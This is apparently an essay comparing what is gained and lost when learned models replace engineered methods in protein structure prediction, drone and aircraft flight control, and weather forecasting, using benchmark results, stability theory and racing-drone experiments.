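What persuaded the field was a blind test. CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, has run every two years since 1994. Laboratories hand over the sequences of proteins whose structures they have not yet made public, research groups submit predictions, and independent assessors compare these with the measurements. A common measure is GDT_TS, which runs from 0 to 100:

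GDT_TS = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

Here P₁ is the percentage of amino acids that lie within 1 ångström (Å) of their measured position, P₂ the percentage within 2 Å, and so on. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, slightly shorter than a typical chemical bond.

At CASP14 in 2020, AlphaFold 2 matched experimental accuracy on 70 of nearly 100 targets, according to The Decoder's *CASP15*. The median best score for single proteins passed 90. In *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*, Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2026) judge that AlphaFold 2 largely solved the problem for single proteins. Scores had almost stopped rising by CASP16 in 2024, which they attribute to the limits of the measurements. *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment* found that predictors had predicted the fold of every target correctly.

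The CASP16 results were less consistent for protein complexes and RNA. The typical score for contacts between proteins in a complex was about 0.8 out of 1. Antibodies bound to their targets were especially hard to predict, probably because the two did not evolve together, so the sequence alignment doesn't show how they fit. One group did well on several of these by using a physics-based docking program to generate starting positions for AlphaFold. For RNA, a relative of DNA that also folds, learned methods were no better than traditional ones, and both did badly without a known structure to copy.

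CASP (2026) aimed its seventeenth round at these weak areas, including immune complexes, ligands, RNA and proteins with few known relatives. The conference opened in Rome on 30 November. The first published account is *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* (Mao and Yang, 2026), a report from the Chinese news agency Xinhua. According to the report, a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin took first place in several categories, including single proteins and immune complexes. The team's system runs several prediction engines in parallel and selects from their candidates. The report relies on the supercomputer centre and gives ranks but no accuracy scores, so readers can't tell from it whether immune complexes have become easier to predict or the team ranked first among weak entries.

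### The Mac1 comparison

The co-folding models AlphaFold 3, Chai-1 and Boltz-2 predict the structure of a protein and a ligand together from the protein's sequence and the ligand's chemical formula. A fair test needs structures that the models never saw in training. A group developing antiviral drugs against Mac1, part of a protein from the virus that causes COVID-19, had 551 unpublished crystal structures of ligands in Mac1's pocket, of which 489 were good enough to use.

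The co-folding models received only the sequence and the formula. DOCK3.7 received a measured structure of Mac1 with an earlier inhibitor in place, which should have been an advantage. The researchers measured the error in each predicted ligand as the root-mean-square deviation over its N atoms, √(Σdᵢ²/N), where dᵢ is the distance between atom i's predicted and actual positions. By convention, a pose (the ligand's position and shape) counts as correct if this deviation is below 2 Å.

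| Program | Ligand in the right part of the pocket | Pose within 2 Å |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 3 | 92% | about 70% |
| Chai-1 | 90% | about 70% |
| Boltz-2 | 93% | 53% |
| DOCK3.7 | 80% | 40% |

This is a large gain over the engineered method. In CASP16, AlphaFold 3 also did much better than AutoDock Vina, a popular docking program, on ligands supplied by drug companies. Kryshtafovych and colleagues write that a chemist choosing the next compound to make would probably want poses accurate to within 1 Å, and only about half of AlphaFold 3's CASP16 poses were that good.

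The models did much worse at predicting the protein's movements. Some ligands push Mac1 into an open state, in which a loop moves by about 8 Å, and others into a twisted state, in which one link of the backbone flips. AlphaFold 3 predicted none of the 20 open states and 4 of the 19 twisted ones, and it predicted a twist in 8 cases where there was none. Crystal packing may have helped hold the protein in these states, which would make the test a little unfair. Yet AlphaFold 3 often placed the ligand correctly even when it got the shape of the pocket wrong. That shape helps hold the ligand in place, so it seems unlikely that the model works out the forces involved.

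### Blocked pockets and the question of memory

Researchers at the University of Basel tested this by altering the sequences of hundreds of proteins so that the binding site had a completely different charge pattern or was blocked altogether. They also altered ligands to prevent binding. In more than half of the cases, the models predicted the same structure as if the sequence were unaltered, according to the university's account, *AI models for drug design fail in physics* (Jacobs, 2025).

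A co-folding model has to put the ligand somewhere, so a pose alone doesn't mean the model predicts that the molecule binds. But the confidence score should have dropped sharply for physically impossible poses, and the models still gave some of them high confidence. A docking program has its own faults, but it would detect a blocked pocket because its contact term rises steeply when atoms overlap.

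The Mac1 group tested for memorisation differently. For each new ligand, they found the most similar one made public before AlphaFold 3's training cutoff, then checked whether ligands with closer matches had more accurate predicted poses. They found no meaningful relationship, and AlphaFold 3 placed some quite unfamiliar ligands to within 1 Å.

The two results are compatible because the tests varied different things. The Mac1 test changed the ligand and kept the pocket. As many as 326 of the group's earlier molecules, mostly small fragments, were already public with the pocket they bind to, and most of the new ligands were variations on a few chemical cores. So the test is good evidence that the models don't just look up the nearest ligand. It doesn't show that they could handle an unfamiliar pocket, and the Basel test, which changed the pocket, suggests that they often wouldn't account for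 the difference. A model that had learned how molecules usually sit in pockets of this kind would produce both results. That is real generalisation, and it is very useful to a chemist improving a drug for a well-studied protein, but much less useful for a new target. Kryshtafovych and colleagues cite a benchmark in which accuracy fell dramatically for novel complexes.

More test data is coming from OpenBind, a project to measure protein–ligand structures in bulk. It has released 717 new structures and its own co-folding model (Colbert, 2026, *New OpenBind-0 model and dataset benchmark co-folding tools in drug discovery*).

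Fold-switching proteins raise the same question without any ligand. One part of the bacterial protein RfaH, for example, changes from a bundle of helices into a flat sheet when the protein binds its partners. Perhaps 4–5% of proteins switch folds, according to *Fold-switching proteins push the boundaries of conformational ensemble prediction* (Lee and Porter, 2026). AlphaFold usually predicts one of the two shapes and misses the other. In a benchmark of about 300,000 predictions for 92 proteins whose second shape was in the training data, AlphaFold found that shape for 35% of the proteins. Among seven proteins whose second shape was not in the training data, it found that shape for one.

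Lee and Porter conclude that AlphaFold recalls proteins' second shapes instead of inferring them. A sample of seven proteins is weak evidence for this, since one success in seven is compatible with a true success rate from under 1% to 58%. Their better evidence comes from CFold, a version of AlphaFold 2 that other researchers retrained without the alternative shapes. CFold found 57% of alternative shapes overall, mostly where the change was small or moderate, but failed systematically on proteins that switch folds.

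Wayment-Steele and colleagues disagree. They sorted the related sequences into clusters, and from some of these AlphaFold 2 predicted the second shape at least half the time. It succeeded less often when they scrambled the columns of those clusters, which should destroy the evolutionary signal. Lee and Porter answer that CFold produced no correct structure in 1,200 attempts from the same clusters. That is a fair point, but CFold was retrained on less data and may simply be a weaker network. Either way, a single AlphaFold structure is not evidence that a protein has only one shape.

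The argument now extends to general-purpose AI. On CASP16 proteins, the best agent in Zheng and colleagues' benchmark, Claude Fable 5.2, had a mean GDT_TS of 56.9 with access to sequence and structure databases and 24.1 without. With the databases, agents scored close to AlphaFold 3 on proteins with a good template, but less than half as high as it did where a search found none. Ouyang's *Frontier models fold proteins with recall, not reasoning* argues that such models are remembering structures.

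### What the confidence score measures

AlphaFold gives each amino acid a score called pLDDT, the predicted local distance difference test. LDDT itself is measured against the true structure. It takes the true distances from one amino acid to its neighbours, finds the share that the prediction reproduces to within 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 Å, and averages the four shares. Shares of 50%, 80%, 90% and 100% give a score of 80. The network learned to predict its own LDDT during training, when the true structures were available. Users see only this predicted score. A pLDDT of 90 or more counts as very high, 70 to 90 as high, 50 to 70 as low and anything less as very low.

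AlphaFold's confidence score is local, so it can be high throughout two halves of a protein even when AlphaFold has put them at the wrong angle to each other. To assess the angle, users have to check a second output, the predicted aligned error.

pLDDT works well on ordinary proteins. At CASP16, organisers supplied about 8,040 AlphaFold models per protein and asked groups to pick out the best. Models chosen by AlphaFold 2's own scores were typically only 0.02 worse than the best on LDDT's scale of 0 to 1, compared with about 0.05 for those chosen by the best independent methods. In the Mac1 test, the co-folding models' confidence was informative but weaker, with a correct pose scoring higher than an incorrect one about three times in four.

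Low scores are also useful because they can indicate disordered regions, the parts of many proteins that have no stable shape. No single set of coordinates can describe these regions. AlphaFold still outputs one, but usually with a low score, and on one benchmark those scores detected disorder better than a leading program built for the purpose. *Fold or flop* (Sarti and Cazals, 2026) reports that across 49 well-studied organisms, 30–40% of all amino acids score below 70. Disorder explains a considerable fraction of these, but many sit deep inside a folded protein, where a low score means that AlphaFold has probably failed.

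Errors are dangerous when the model gives them high confidence scores. Sarti and Cazals describe two recurrent kinds that AlphaFold 2 frequently scores above 70. One is helices of 100 to 300 amino acids, often with sharp bends that a real helix would be unlikely to have, and the other is long coils of stacked strands called beta solenoids. They also cite work in which changing five amino acids, in ways that should make no biological difference, led to a drastically different predicted structure with similar confidence. In the Mac1 set, every program failed on one flexible ligand, yet AlphaFold 3 gave its prediction 86 out of 100 and Chai-1 gave its own 0.91 out of 1. The scores were probably high because the models correctly placed one part of the molecule, a familiar chemical group.

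Protein structure predictors can be confidently wrong in the same way as the learned covariance in inertial navigation, but with proteins, researchers have catalogued some of the failures afterwards because they have so many predictions to look through. Sarti and Cazals used their catalogue to build a separate check. It compares how tightly the chain packs around each amino acid with 100,000 labelled examples, and marks down the false helices. They could not measure its accuracy in the usual way because some of the labels are wrong.

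Users may also want a probability, but AlphaFold's raw confidence scores are not probabilities. *Calibrating AlphaFold confidence scores for interface quality* (Elofsson, Sagadinov and Viliuga, 2026) converts the scores for the contact between two proteins into the probability that the predicted contact is good enough. The method, isotonic regression, fits a curve on which a higher score never gives a lower probability. Like any calibration, it depends on future proteins resembling those used to fit the curve.

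### Why biologists could accept the loss

Structural biologists who switched to learned models lost an explanation for each prediction and a list of failure modes that people could work out in advance. They didn't lose a guarantee of correctness, because older methods such as Rosetta never provided one. Rosetta's predictions could be explained, but its structures were much less accurate.

Scientists can test a predicted structure before anyone comes to harm. Checking a model's output instead of the model itself is a general strategy, but few fields can do it this safely. A crystallographer can compare the prediction with X-ray data, and a chemist can make the molecule and see whether it binds. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reports that laboratory tests of proteins designed by a general-purpose model found signs of binding across five targets. A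 drug candidate must then pass animal studies and clinical trials. If the predicted pose was wrong, the company has usually lost some money and a few months.

AlphaFold 2 has done well under this arrangement. When researchers screened large libraries of molecules against its predicted structures and against measured ones, they found similar numbers of new ligands, of similar quality, with each.

Experiments offer less protection when there are too many predictions to test. Google DeepMind and EMBL-EBI's *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database* holds over 260 million predicted structures, and *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts* (Callaway and Naddaf, 2026) describes a still larger atlas from a model called ESMFold2. Laboratories will never check most of these predictions. Other databases build on them, and some developers train new models on the ones with high confidence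 scores, so errors in those predictions can spread.

Drug screening has a similar problem. Suppose a program examines 10 million molecules, of which 1,000 bind the target. If it accepts 80% of the binders and only 1% of the rest, it delivers 800 binders mixed with about 100,000 molecules that don't bind. Experiments can weed those out, but that costs money. Experiments will never find the other 200 binders, because nobody makes the molecules that the program rejects.

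The Mac1 group also evaluated the models on this task, using molecules that earlier docking campaigns had picked and laboratories had then tested. The figures below give the percent chance that a true binder scores higher than a non-binder, so random guessing would score 50.

| Target (molecules tested) | DOCK3.7 | Boltz-2 affinity | AlphaFold 3 confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ2 receptor (506) | 79 | 84 | 56 |
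| AmpC β-lactamase (1,293) | 77 | 68 | 61 |
| Dopamine D4 receptor (541) | about 71 | about 71 | 46 |

AlphaFold 3 was one of the best models at placing known ligands, but it was close to useless at distinguishing them from molecules that don't bind. Boltz-2, which has a separate component for predicting how strongly a molecule binds, roughly matched docking, but docking is about 10,000 times faster. The comparison favours docking in one way, because most of the molecules tested had been chosen by docking. Still, a company that replaced its docking program because of the results for placing ligands would have made a mistake it might not have discovered.

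Regulatory submissions are the other weak point, because a prediction might be used in place of an experiment. In January 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published draft guidance on AI models that support decisions about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. Under the draft, the applicant would define the question and the model's exact role in answering it, then judge the risk from how much the decision relies on the model and how bad a wrong decision would be. The applicant would then plan and document evidence of the model's credibility in proportion to that risk, much as the assurance effort in aviation depends on how severe a failure would be.

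The FDA's 2025 draft guidance explicitly excludes drug discovery, so a company can use AlphaFold to choose which molecules to make without showing the FDA that AlphaFold is credible. If the company used a predicted structure to argue that it could skip a safety test, the guidance would apply. A final version could differ from the draft, and even final FDA guidance of this kind is a recommendation.

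## What is gained and lost in control?

A chemist can test a predicted protein structure before anyone relies on it, but a controller's output moves a machine within milliseconds, so engineers need evidence beforehand that the machine won't go out of control or shake itself apart. Control theory supplies much of that evidence for engineered controllers. Learned controllers can now fly a drone faster than engineered ones, but most of the theory doesn't apply to them.

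### Feedback, margins and Lyapunov's method

In feedback control, a controller measures how far a machine is from where it should be, issues a correction, and measures again. Suppose a drone should hover above a mark and has drifted x metres to one side. A simple controller commands a velocity of −kx, where k is the gain. With a gain of 2 per second, a drone that is 1 m off moves back at 2 m/s and slows as it approaches the mark.

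Delay can turn this correction into a hazard. If the sensors and motors together take 0.2 seconds to respond, the drone moves according to where it was 0.2 seconds ago, so it keeps going after it has reached the mark. With a small gain the overshoots shrink, and with a large gain each one is bigger than the last. For a drone that follows its velocity commands exactly, apart from a delay τ, the loop is stable as long as

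kτ < π/2 ≈ 1.57

In the example kτ is 0.4, so the gain could rise by a factor of 3.9, the gain margin, before the loop became unstable. With the gain unchanged, the total delay could grow from 0.2 to 0.79 seconds. Engineers usually state this extra delay as an angle, the phase margin. They measure it at the frequency where an oscillation goes once round the loop and comes back the same size, here about one cycle every three seconds. At that frequency, the correction could arrive 0.59 seconds later before it reinforced the oscillation, which is 67 degrees of a 360-degree cycle.

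A certifier can use these margins to work out how wrong the designers' assumptions can be before the loop becomes unstable. The real motors may have a stronger effect than in the model because the drone is carrying less weight, and a new camera may add delay. Suppose tests show that the response never exceeds the model's by more than 50% and that the delay never exceeds 0.3 seconds. Even with both at their limits, kτ is only 0.9, so the loop stays stable. Aircraft designers commonly aim for a gain margin of at least two and a phase margin of at least 45 degrees.

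Margins of this kind apply to linear loops, in which doubling the error doubles the correction. For other systems engineers can use a method from the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov. They look for a function V of the machine's state that is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and always falling. For the hovering drone without delay, V = x² works:

dV/dt = 2x · dx/dt = −2kx²

This is negative unless x is zero, so the drone gets closer to the mark from every starting point, including those nobody has simulated. A top speed makes the loop nonlinear, but the argument still holds because the drone still moves towards the mark. However, the argument applies only to the equations, which leave out the delay. A suitable V can also be hard to find for a complicated machine, although computers can now find and check one for some neural controllers.

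### Planning ahead with a model

Unlike the two earlier examples, model predictive control (MPC) looks ahead, using a mathematical model of the machine. Many times a second, the controller searches for the sequence of commands that minimizes an objective function over a short horizon while staying within limits such as maximum thrust. It carries out only the first command, measures the machine's new state and repeats the search.

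A drone flying towards a wall at 10 m/s that can brake at 5 m/s² needs two seconds and 10 m to stop. An MPC controller with a two-second horizon predicts the collision early enough to avoid it. With a one-second horizon, it would not predict the collision until the drone was less than 10 m away, which is too late to stop.

Reviewers can read the model, cost function and limits in model predictive control (MPC), but these don't prove that the controller is stable. *Learning Robust Agile Flight Control with Stability Guarantees* (Pries and Ryll, 2025) notes that nonlinear MPC for drones has no rigorous stability proof, and that its search tends to fail when the drone is too far from the planned path. So the most capable engineered controllers already lacked some of the assurance that simpler control loops provide.

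### The Zurich comparison

The most careful test of learned control against MPC comes from drone racing, where a four-rotor drone must fly through a series of gates as fast as possible. *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing* (Song, Romero and colleagues, 2023) compared three controllers at the University of Zurich.

The first spent hours calculating the fastest possible trajectory in advance, then used MPC to follow it. The second, contouring control, followed a path without a timetable, and balanced progress along the path against distance from it. The third was a small neural network that the researchers trained by reinforcement learning, which means trial and error in a simulator with a numerical reward. At each step the reward was

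r = (previous distance to the next gate) − (new distance) − 0.01 × (rotation rate)

with a penalty of 10 for a collision and a bonus of 10 for finishing. A drone that gets 0.3 m closer to the gate while turning at 5 radians per second earns 0.25.

All three designs relied on the same simple model of the drone. The researchers first tested them in simulation from 50 random starting positions, using that model with random errors in thrust and drag. They then switched to a more realistic aerodynamic model and finally to a real drone.

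| Controller | Simple model | Realistic model | Real drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory tracking with MPC | 44% finished, 4.92 s a lap | 0% finished | 0% finished |
| Contouring control | 76%, 5.03 s | 20%, 5.34 s | 50%, 5.54 s |
| Reinforcement learning | 100%, 5.14 s | 100%, 5.26 s | 85%, 5.35 s |

The trajectory tracker had the fastest laps under the conditions it was designed for and failed under all others. A time-optimal trajectory uses all the thrust the motors have, which leaves none for correcting errors. Engineers can keep some in reserve by planning with less thrust than the drone can deliver. In earlier work on the same track, the tracker finished every run this way, at 6.12 seconds a lap. The learned policy (the network's rule for turning measurements into commands) was 13% faster than this cautious version but failed in 15% of real runs.

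The learned controller did better on a more powerful drone, completing all 15 laps in one series and reaching 108 km/h. It also outraced three human champions, helped by a motion-capture system around the hall that supplied nearly perfect position data and a computer that reacted with less delay than the pilots.

Song and colleagues tested two explanations for the learned policy's success. One was that reinforcement learning is better at finding good commands. To check this, they trained a network to follow the time-optimal trajectory, using the same objective that MPC minimised. The network followed the trajectory less accurately than MPC did, under both the simple and the realistic model, so better optimisation can't be the reason for the policy's success.

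The researchers tested the other explanation, the goal, by using the same learning algorithm to train two networks, rewarding one for following the trajectory and the other for progress towards the gates. Only the second got through every gate under realistic aerodynamics. A planned trajectory fixes where the drone should be at each instant, so a drone that can't keep up may cut a corner to catch up and hit a gate. The network rewarded for progress didn't have to be at a set place at a set time, so it could take a different path.

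The trajectory that held the engineered system back also gave reviewers something to inspect. An engineer can check before the flight that it clears every gate, and can work out after a crash whether the plan or the tracking was at fault. Song and colleagues say that engineers favour splitting the job this way largely because people can interpret what each part produces. The learned system gained its extra speed by dropping the trajectory, so reviewers can no longer use it as evidence.

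### MonoRace and the parts that stayed engineered

In April 2025 a drone from Delft University of Technology beat three human champions in Abu Dhabi. The organisers controlled the track and the hardware. The drone carried one camera and an IMU, and used no motion capture. *An AI-racing drone beat the best humans and set a world record* (DeGeurin, 2026) describes it as the first AI-controlled drone to beat a human pilot in an international racing competition. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works.

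The controller is a tiny network with three layers of 64 neurons. It runs 500 times a second on the drone's flight controller and commands the four motors directly. In a conventional drone, an outer loop turns a position error into a desired tilt, and an inner loop turns that tilt into motor speeds. An engineer can test the inner loop alone and measure its margins. The Delft team removed the inner loop because such loops behave unpredictably when the motors are close to their limits, as they are much of the time in a racing drone.

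A second network marks the gates in the camera image. Most of what lies between the two networks is engineered:

- a line detector finds the edges of each gate and calculates where its corners are;
- a geometric calculation turns the corners into a position, using the known size and place of the gates;
- a Kalman filter combines that position with the IMU readings and rejects measurements that are too far from its own estimate;
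- a set of equations for the drone's motion provides a check on the accelerometer.

The same equations served as the simulator for training the controller. People can still analyse much of how the system estimates its position, as they can with TLIO in inertial navigation, but not how it decides what to do.

The drone flew two laps of eleven gates in 17.18 seconds in the quarter-final and 16.59 in the semi-final. The organisers' results list no times for its opponents in those heats or for either finalist, though a team member, Robin Ferede, told the European Space Agency that the drone crossed the line first in the final. The pilot who lost to it in the semi-final later recorded 19.71 seconds, so the evidence for the drone's speed advantage doesn't depend on the final.

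This kind of network was first meant for spacecraft. Engineers on the ground normally plan a spacecraft's manoeuvres in detail, and the spacecraft carries them out. ESA's researchers wanted a single network to do both jobs on board (ESA, 2025). According to TU Delft, conventional optimal control needs too much computing for a small satellite or drone, and the networks reproduced its results with orders of magnitude less processing time. ESA's researchers turned to drones as an accessible test platform before flying real spacecraft. Spacecraft don't have to cope with air, but variations in gravity can affect their control. The race is useful evidence that such a network can control real hardware in demanding conditions, but it is still very different from a flight in space.

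### Where learned control has and hasn't won

Czechmanowski, Węgrzynowski and colleagues (2025) point out in *On learning racing policies with reinforcement learning* that learned controllers have also worked on four-legged robots, but had consistently lost to optimisation-based control in real car racing. Their own learned policy narrowly beat a state-of-the-art model predictive controller. On a 17 m track, its fastest lap with a model car was 0.078 seconds quicker than the controller's and 0.286 seconds quicker than an expert human's.

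The gain can be larger once a car is already sliding. Electronic stability control is good at preventing a skid, but it isn't designed to get a car out of one. *Race to Recovery* (Ilie, Cabral and Givigi, 2026) trained a network to race by drifting, then retrained it to regain control. Over 294 simulated loss-of-control states, the network recovered 187% more often than a simple path-following rule, and it also beat a model predictive controller (MPC). On a physical 1:10-scale car, it recovered from the hardest state tested half the time, while the simple rule never did. Nobody has a formula for which states a car can recover from at all, so these success rates are the main evidence available.

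For less extreme tasks, the advantage may disappear. *Leveling the Playing Field* (Kunapuli, Welde and colleagues, 2025) found that many published comparisons had favoured the network. Researchers typically train a network on the exact task with a precise objective, then compare it with a conventional controller tuned by hand, often for hovering. The network may also receive information about the upcoming path that the conventional controller lacks.

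Kunapuli and colleagues removed these advantages in a test where a drone had to move the end of a fixed arm along a curve. They compared the network with a geometric controller, which uses explicit formulas to calculate thrust and rotation from the position and attitude errors. An automatic tuner chose the controller's eight gains using the same reward that trained the network. The two performed about equally in most tests. The network recovered faster from an initial error, while the geometric controller settled closer to the path, so the network was better at agile tasks and the geometric controller at slower ones. An operator who chose the network for slow bridge inspections could therefore lose both the stability analysis and some accuracy.

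### Evidence from simulators and crashes

A learned controller has no equivalent of kτ < π/2. Engineers can calculate how a trained network's output responds to small changes in its input at one flight condition, and work out a stability margin there. But that margin holds only near that condition, and a racing drone's flight condition changes constantly.

Developers instead train the network on many simulated machines with different properties, a method called domain randomisation. The Delft team varied most of the drone's parameters by 40–50% for most of its networks. It then tested each network on 100 simulated flights with 30% variation, and about 90% succeeded. On the fastest real lap, the measured forces and motor speeds sometimes fell outside the 30% range, yet the drone stayed stable.

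This is a sort of experimental margin, but it is weaker than the gain margin, which covers every gain up to the limit, at least in the model. The simulated flights only sample the range, and about one in ten failed, so staying within 30% doesn't ensure that the drone is safe.

Randomisation also has drawbacks. When Czechmanowski and colleagues varied the tyre friction more during training, their car left the track less but took longer over each lap. Varying all the car's parameters, rather than friction alone, made it slower still and worse at staying on the track. They concluded that randomisation can't make up for an inaccurate simulator.

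The Delft researchers first trained their networks to copy mathematically optimal solutions. These networks worked perfectly in simulation but crashed real drones. Ferede told ESA that this "reality gap" remained however much they improved the model. Reinforcement learning with randomisation narrowed the gap enough to win a race. Even then, the simulator predicted lap times well but was less good at predicting crash rates, which matter more for assurance. Its crash predictions were weaker because it didn't accurately model the position errors that come from the camera.

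Bahnam and colleagues report that the winning network in the solo time trial completed five of its seven flights. In the other two, manoeuvres of up to 7 g, combined with vibration and noise, pushed the accelerometer past its 16 g limit. Its readings became wildly wrong, so the Kalman filter lost track of the drone's position and the drone crashed.

To correct this, the team compared the accelerometer reading with the acceleration calculated from the drone's equations of motion, and used the calculated value when the two differed by more than 22 m/s². The next three flights succeeded, but three successes out of three are compatible with a true success rate as low as 29%. The better evidence is that the corrected filter, when run on recordings of the failed flights, tracked the drone correctly into the crash.

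Other failures came from the camera. Its long cable bent under high thrust and touched other electronics, and across ten flights the interference corrupted between 8% and 75% of the images. The drone survived most of this because engineered checks rejected bad measurements. It crashed once when the camera failed completely, and once after flying more than 25 m without a valid image. In a race between four autonomous drones, it flew into another team's drone because it could not detect other drones. The slowest and most reliable network completed 38 of 43 flights, and the team attributes most of the failures to development or hardware problems.

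The control network is not the only cause in any of these accounts, but it was trained as if the position estimate were perfect, and it flew hard enough to upset the sensor that the estimate depends on. A designer who plans a trajectory chooses its accelerations and can check them against the sensor's limit before the flight, whereas the team using a learned policy had to fly the drone to learn whether it would exceed that limit. A monitor that switches to a backup controller might catch some failures, but it would also need a reliable position estimate.

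The winning network was also very new. Ferede told ESA that the team fine-tuned it between runs during the final tournament. This made sense for a race, but each round of training produces a different function, so a test record from the old network doesn't automatically apply to the new one.

### A learned correction to a stable controller

Designers can avoid some of these problems by keeping a conventional controller and letting a network adjust its commands. Pries and Ryll built such a system for drones, with a base controller that can stabilise the drone by itself. A mathematical model predicts the drone's next state from its last state and command. The difference between the predicted and measured states is the disturbance, caused, for example, by a gust of wind. A network turns recent disturbances into an extra acceleration, which the software adds to the base controller's command.

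If the model is exact, the drone's own commands don't affect this difference, so the network isn't part of a feedback loop. Its output acts like an outside push on a system that is already stable. Pries and Ryll also chose a type of network that is stable whatever its weights are, so training can't undo that stability.

The kind of stability they prove is contraction. Take two copies of a system that start in different states and receive the same inputs. The system is contracting if the gap between them shrinks exponentially:

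|x₁(t) − x₂(t)| ≤ β αᵗ |x₁(0) − x₂(0)|, with α below 1

If α is 0.9 and β is 1, a gap of 1 m shrinks to 12 cm in 20 steps. Lyapunov's method shows that a system approaches a particular resting state. Contraction doesn't require knowing that state, so it suits a drone that is always moving.

In simulation, with a drone 30% heavier than the controllers expected, the hybrid crashed in none of 30 test flights, the base controller in 7% and MPC in 10%. Under a push of 15 newtons, about twice the drone's weight, the hybrid crashed in 3% of flights, the base controller in 7% and MPC in 27%. MPC was still more accurate on two of three trajectories that demanded more than the motors could deliver. On a real drone in strong wind, the hybrid tracked better than the other two controllers.

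The guarantee is narrower than the paper's phrase "universal stability guarantees" suggests. When the model is wrong, the difference between prediction and measurement depends on the drone's commands. Pries and Ryll acknowledge that this creates a feedback loop through the network, which could destabilise the drone. To rule this out, designers have to limit how sharply the network's output can change with its input. The limit depends on how wrong the model might be, so engineers still need to estimate the model's error, as they do when they use a gain margin. The proof also assumes that the base controller stabilises the drone, which is harder to ensure when the motors reach their limits.

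### The price of a certifiable autopilot

Pries and Ryll compared their hybrid with conventional controllers, so their flight results don't measure how much performance is lost to the guarantee relative to a fully learned controller. *Reinforcement Learning Optimized Flight Control for Interception of High-Altitude Maneuvering Targets* (Gaudet, November 2026) comes closer. It compares three autopilots for a very fast aircraft, with 5,000 simulated flights for each condition.

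The first design is a conventional autopilot. Engineers optimise its gains at a set of speeds, altitudes and angles, and interpolate between them. The second adds a network that adjusts the gains during flight. In the third, a network replaces the autopilot and moves the control surfaces directly. The second could be certified much like the first, because engineers could restrict the network to gains that leave an adequate linear margin.

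In ideal conditions, all three autopilots met the accuracy requirement every time. In one harder case, which included aerodynamic errors of up to 10%, the conventional autopilot met it in 70% of flights, the gain-adjusting one in 80% and the fully learned one in 95%. The gain-adjusting autopilot is the easier of the two learned designs to certify, but choosing it over the fully learned one would mean four times as many failures in this case. With aerodynamic errors of up to 40%, the figures were 60%, 70% and 84%, so the gain-adjusting autopilot failed about twice as often as the fully learned one.

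In one respect, these numbers probably overstate how much performance is lost by using the gain-adjusting network instead of the fully learned autopilot. Gaudet trained the fully learned autopilot in stages, with aerodynamic errors of up to 40%, but trained the gain-adjusting network with errors of up to only 10%. Kunapuli and colleagues warned about this kind of unequal training. The network's adjustments also sometimes hit their permitted limit, which suggests to Gaudet that more tuning might have helped.

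The numbers may understate the trade-off between performance and assurance in another respect. Gaudet proposes limiting the controller gains to those with adequate margins but doesn't report results with that restriction, which could reduce the network's benefit. The restriction also wouldn't fully prove stability, because a loop that is stable at each fixed setting of its gains can still become unstable if the gains change quickly enough.

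Gaudet also cautions against trusting linear margins too far, even for the conventional autopilot. To calculate them, engineers replace the aircraft's real behaviour near one flight condition with a linear approximation. A simple equation shows what can go wrong:

dx/dt = −x + x³

Near zero the cubic term is negligible, so the linear approximation is dx/dt = −x, which is stable. This correctly predicts that a disturbance of 0.5 dies away, but the approximation doesn't apply to large disturbances. At 1.5 the right-hand side of the full equation is about +1.9, and the disturbance grows without limit.

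The danger increases as the aerodynamics become more nonlinear, which can happen at very high speeds. The real aerodynamics may also differ from the simulated ones, so a margin calculated from the simulation may not exist in flight. Designers can ask for a bigger margin, but that reduces performance. Gaudet concludes that the conventional autopilot isn't provably stable in these conditions either, and needs extensive randomised simulation before a flight test.

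That weakens the case for preferring a conventional autopilot because it is proven, at least for aircraft like this one. A conventional autopilot still has a practical advantage, because engineers can calculate its margins at every design point and concentrate their simulations where the margins are thinnest. The developers of a fully learned autopilot have much less information for deciding what to simulate.

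## What is gained and lost in weather forecasting?

European and US forecasting centres now run learned models every day, alongside the physics-based models that specialists have refined for more than half a century. Forecasters can check each forecast against the actual weather within days, so they get a real test of their models every day, whereas the developers of a learned autopilot have to decide in advance which flights to simulate.

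### How a physics-based forecast works

Numerical weather prediction divides the atmosphere into a grid of boxes and calculates how the air in each one will change. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), an intergovernmental organisation, calls its physics-based model the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS). Its boxes are about 9 km wide, according to *MAUSAM* (2025), a study of monsoon forecasts, so covering the Earth takes about 6 million columns of them. For the eastward wind u, the calculation starts from Newton's second law, which in simplified form is

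du/dt = −(1/ρ) ∂p/∂x + f v + F

Here p is the pressure, ρ the density of the air and v the northward wind. The pressure term represents the push of air from high pressure towards low, f v represents the effect of the Earth's rotation, and F covers friction and other small-scale effects. The program replaces the slope ∂p/∂x with the pressure difference between neighbouring boxes divided by the distance between them. It then calculates the wind a few minutes ahead and repeats the calculation from there. It uses similar equations for temperature and moisture.

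A thundercloud can fit inside a single box, so these equations can't represent it. Specialists write separate schemes that estimate the effects of clouds and turbulence from the average conditions in the box. The schemes are approximate, but people know many of their faults. For example, physics-based models have well-documented trouble with the stable layer of air that forms near the ground at night (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026, *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*).

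The model also needs a starting state for every box, including those with no instruments nearby. Software takes a recent short forecast and corrects it towards the latest observations, giving more weight to whichever is less uncertain, much as the Kalman filter does in navigation. Meteorologists call the result an analysis. Small errors in the analysis grow, so ECMWF runs an ensemble of 50 forecasts from slightly different starting states. If 15 of them produce rain in Paris, the forecast chance of rain is 30%.

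### How a network steps the atmosphere forward

A reanalysis applies the same correction process to decades of old observations to produce a complete record of past weather. Most learned forecasters train on ERA5, ECMWF's reanalysis. The network learns to predict the state of the atmosphere some hours ahead, often six, from its current state. With six-hour steps, the software makes a ten-day forecast by running the network 40 times, using each output as the next input.

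ECMWF's learned system is the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS). ECMWF says it trained the current ensemble version on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2022, and then on its own operational analyses from 2018 to 2024.

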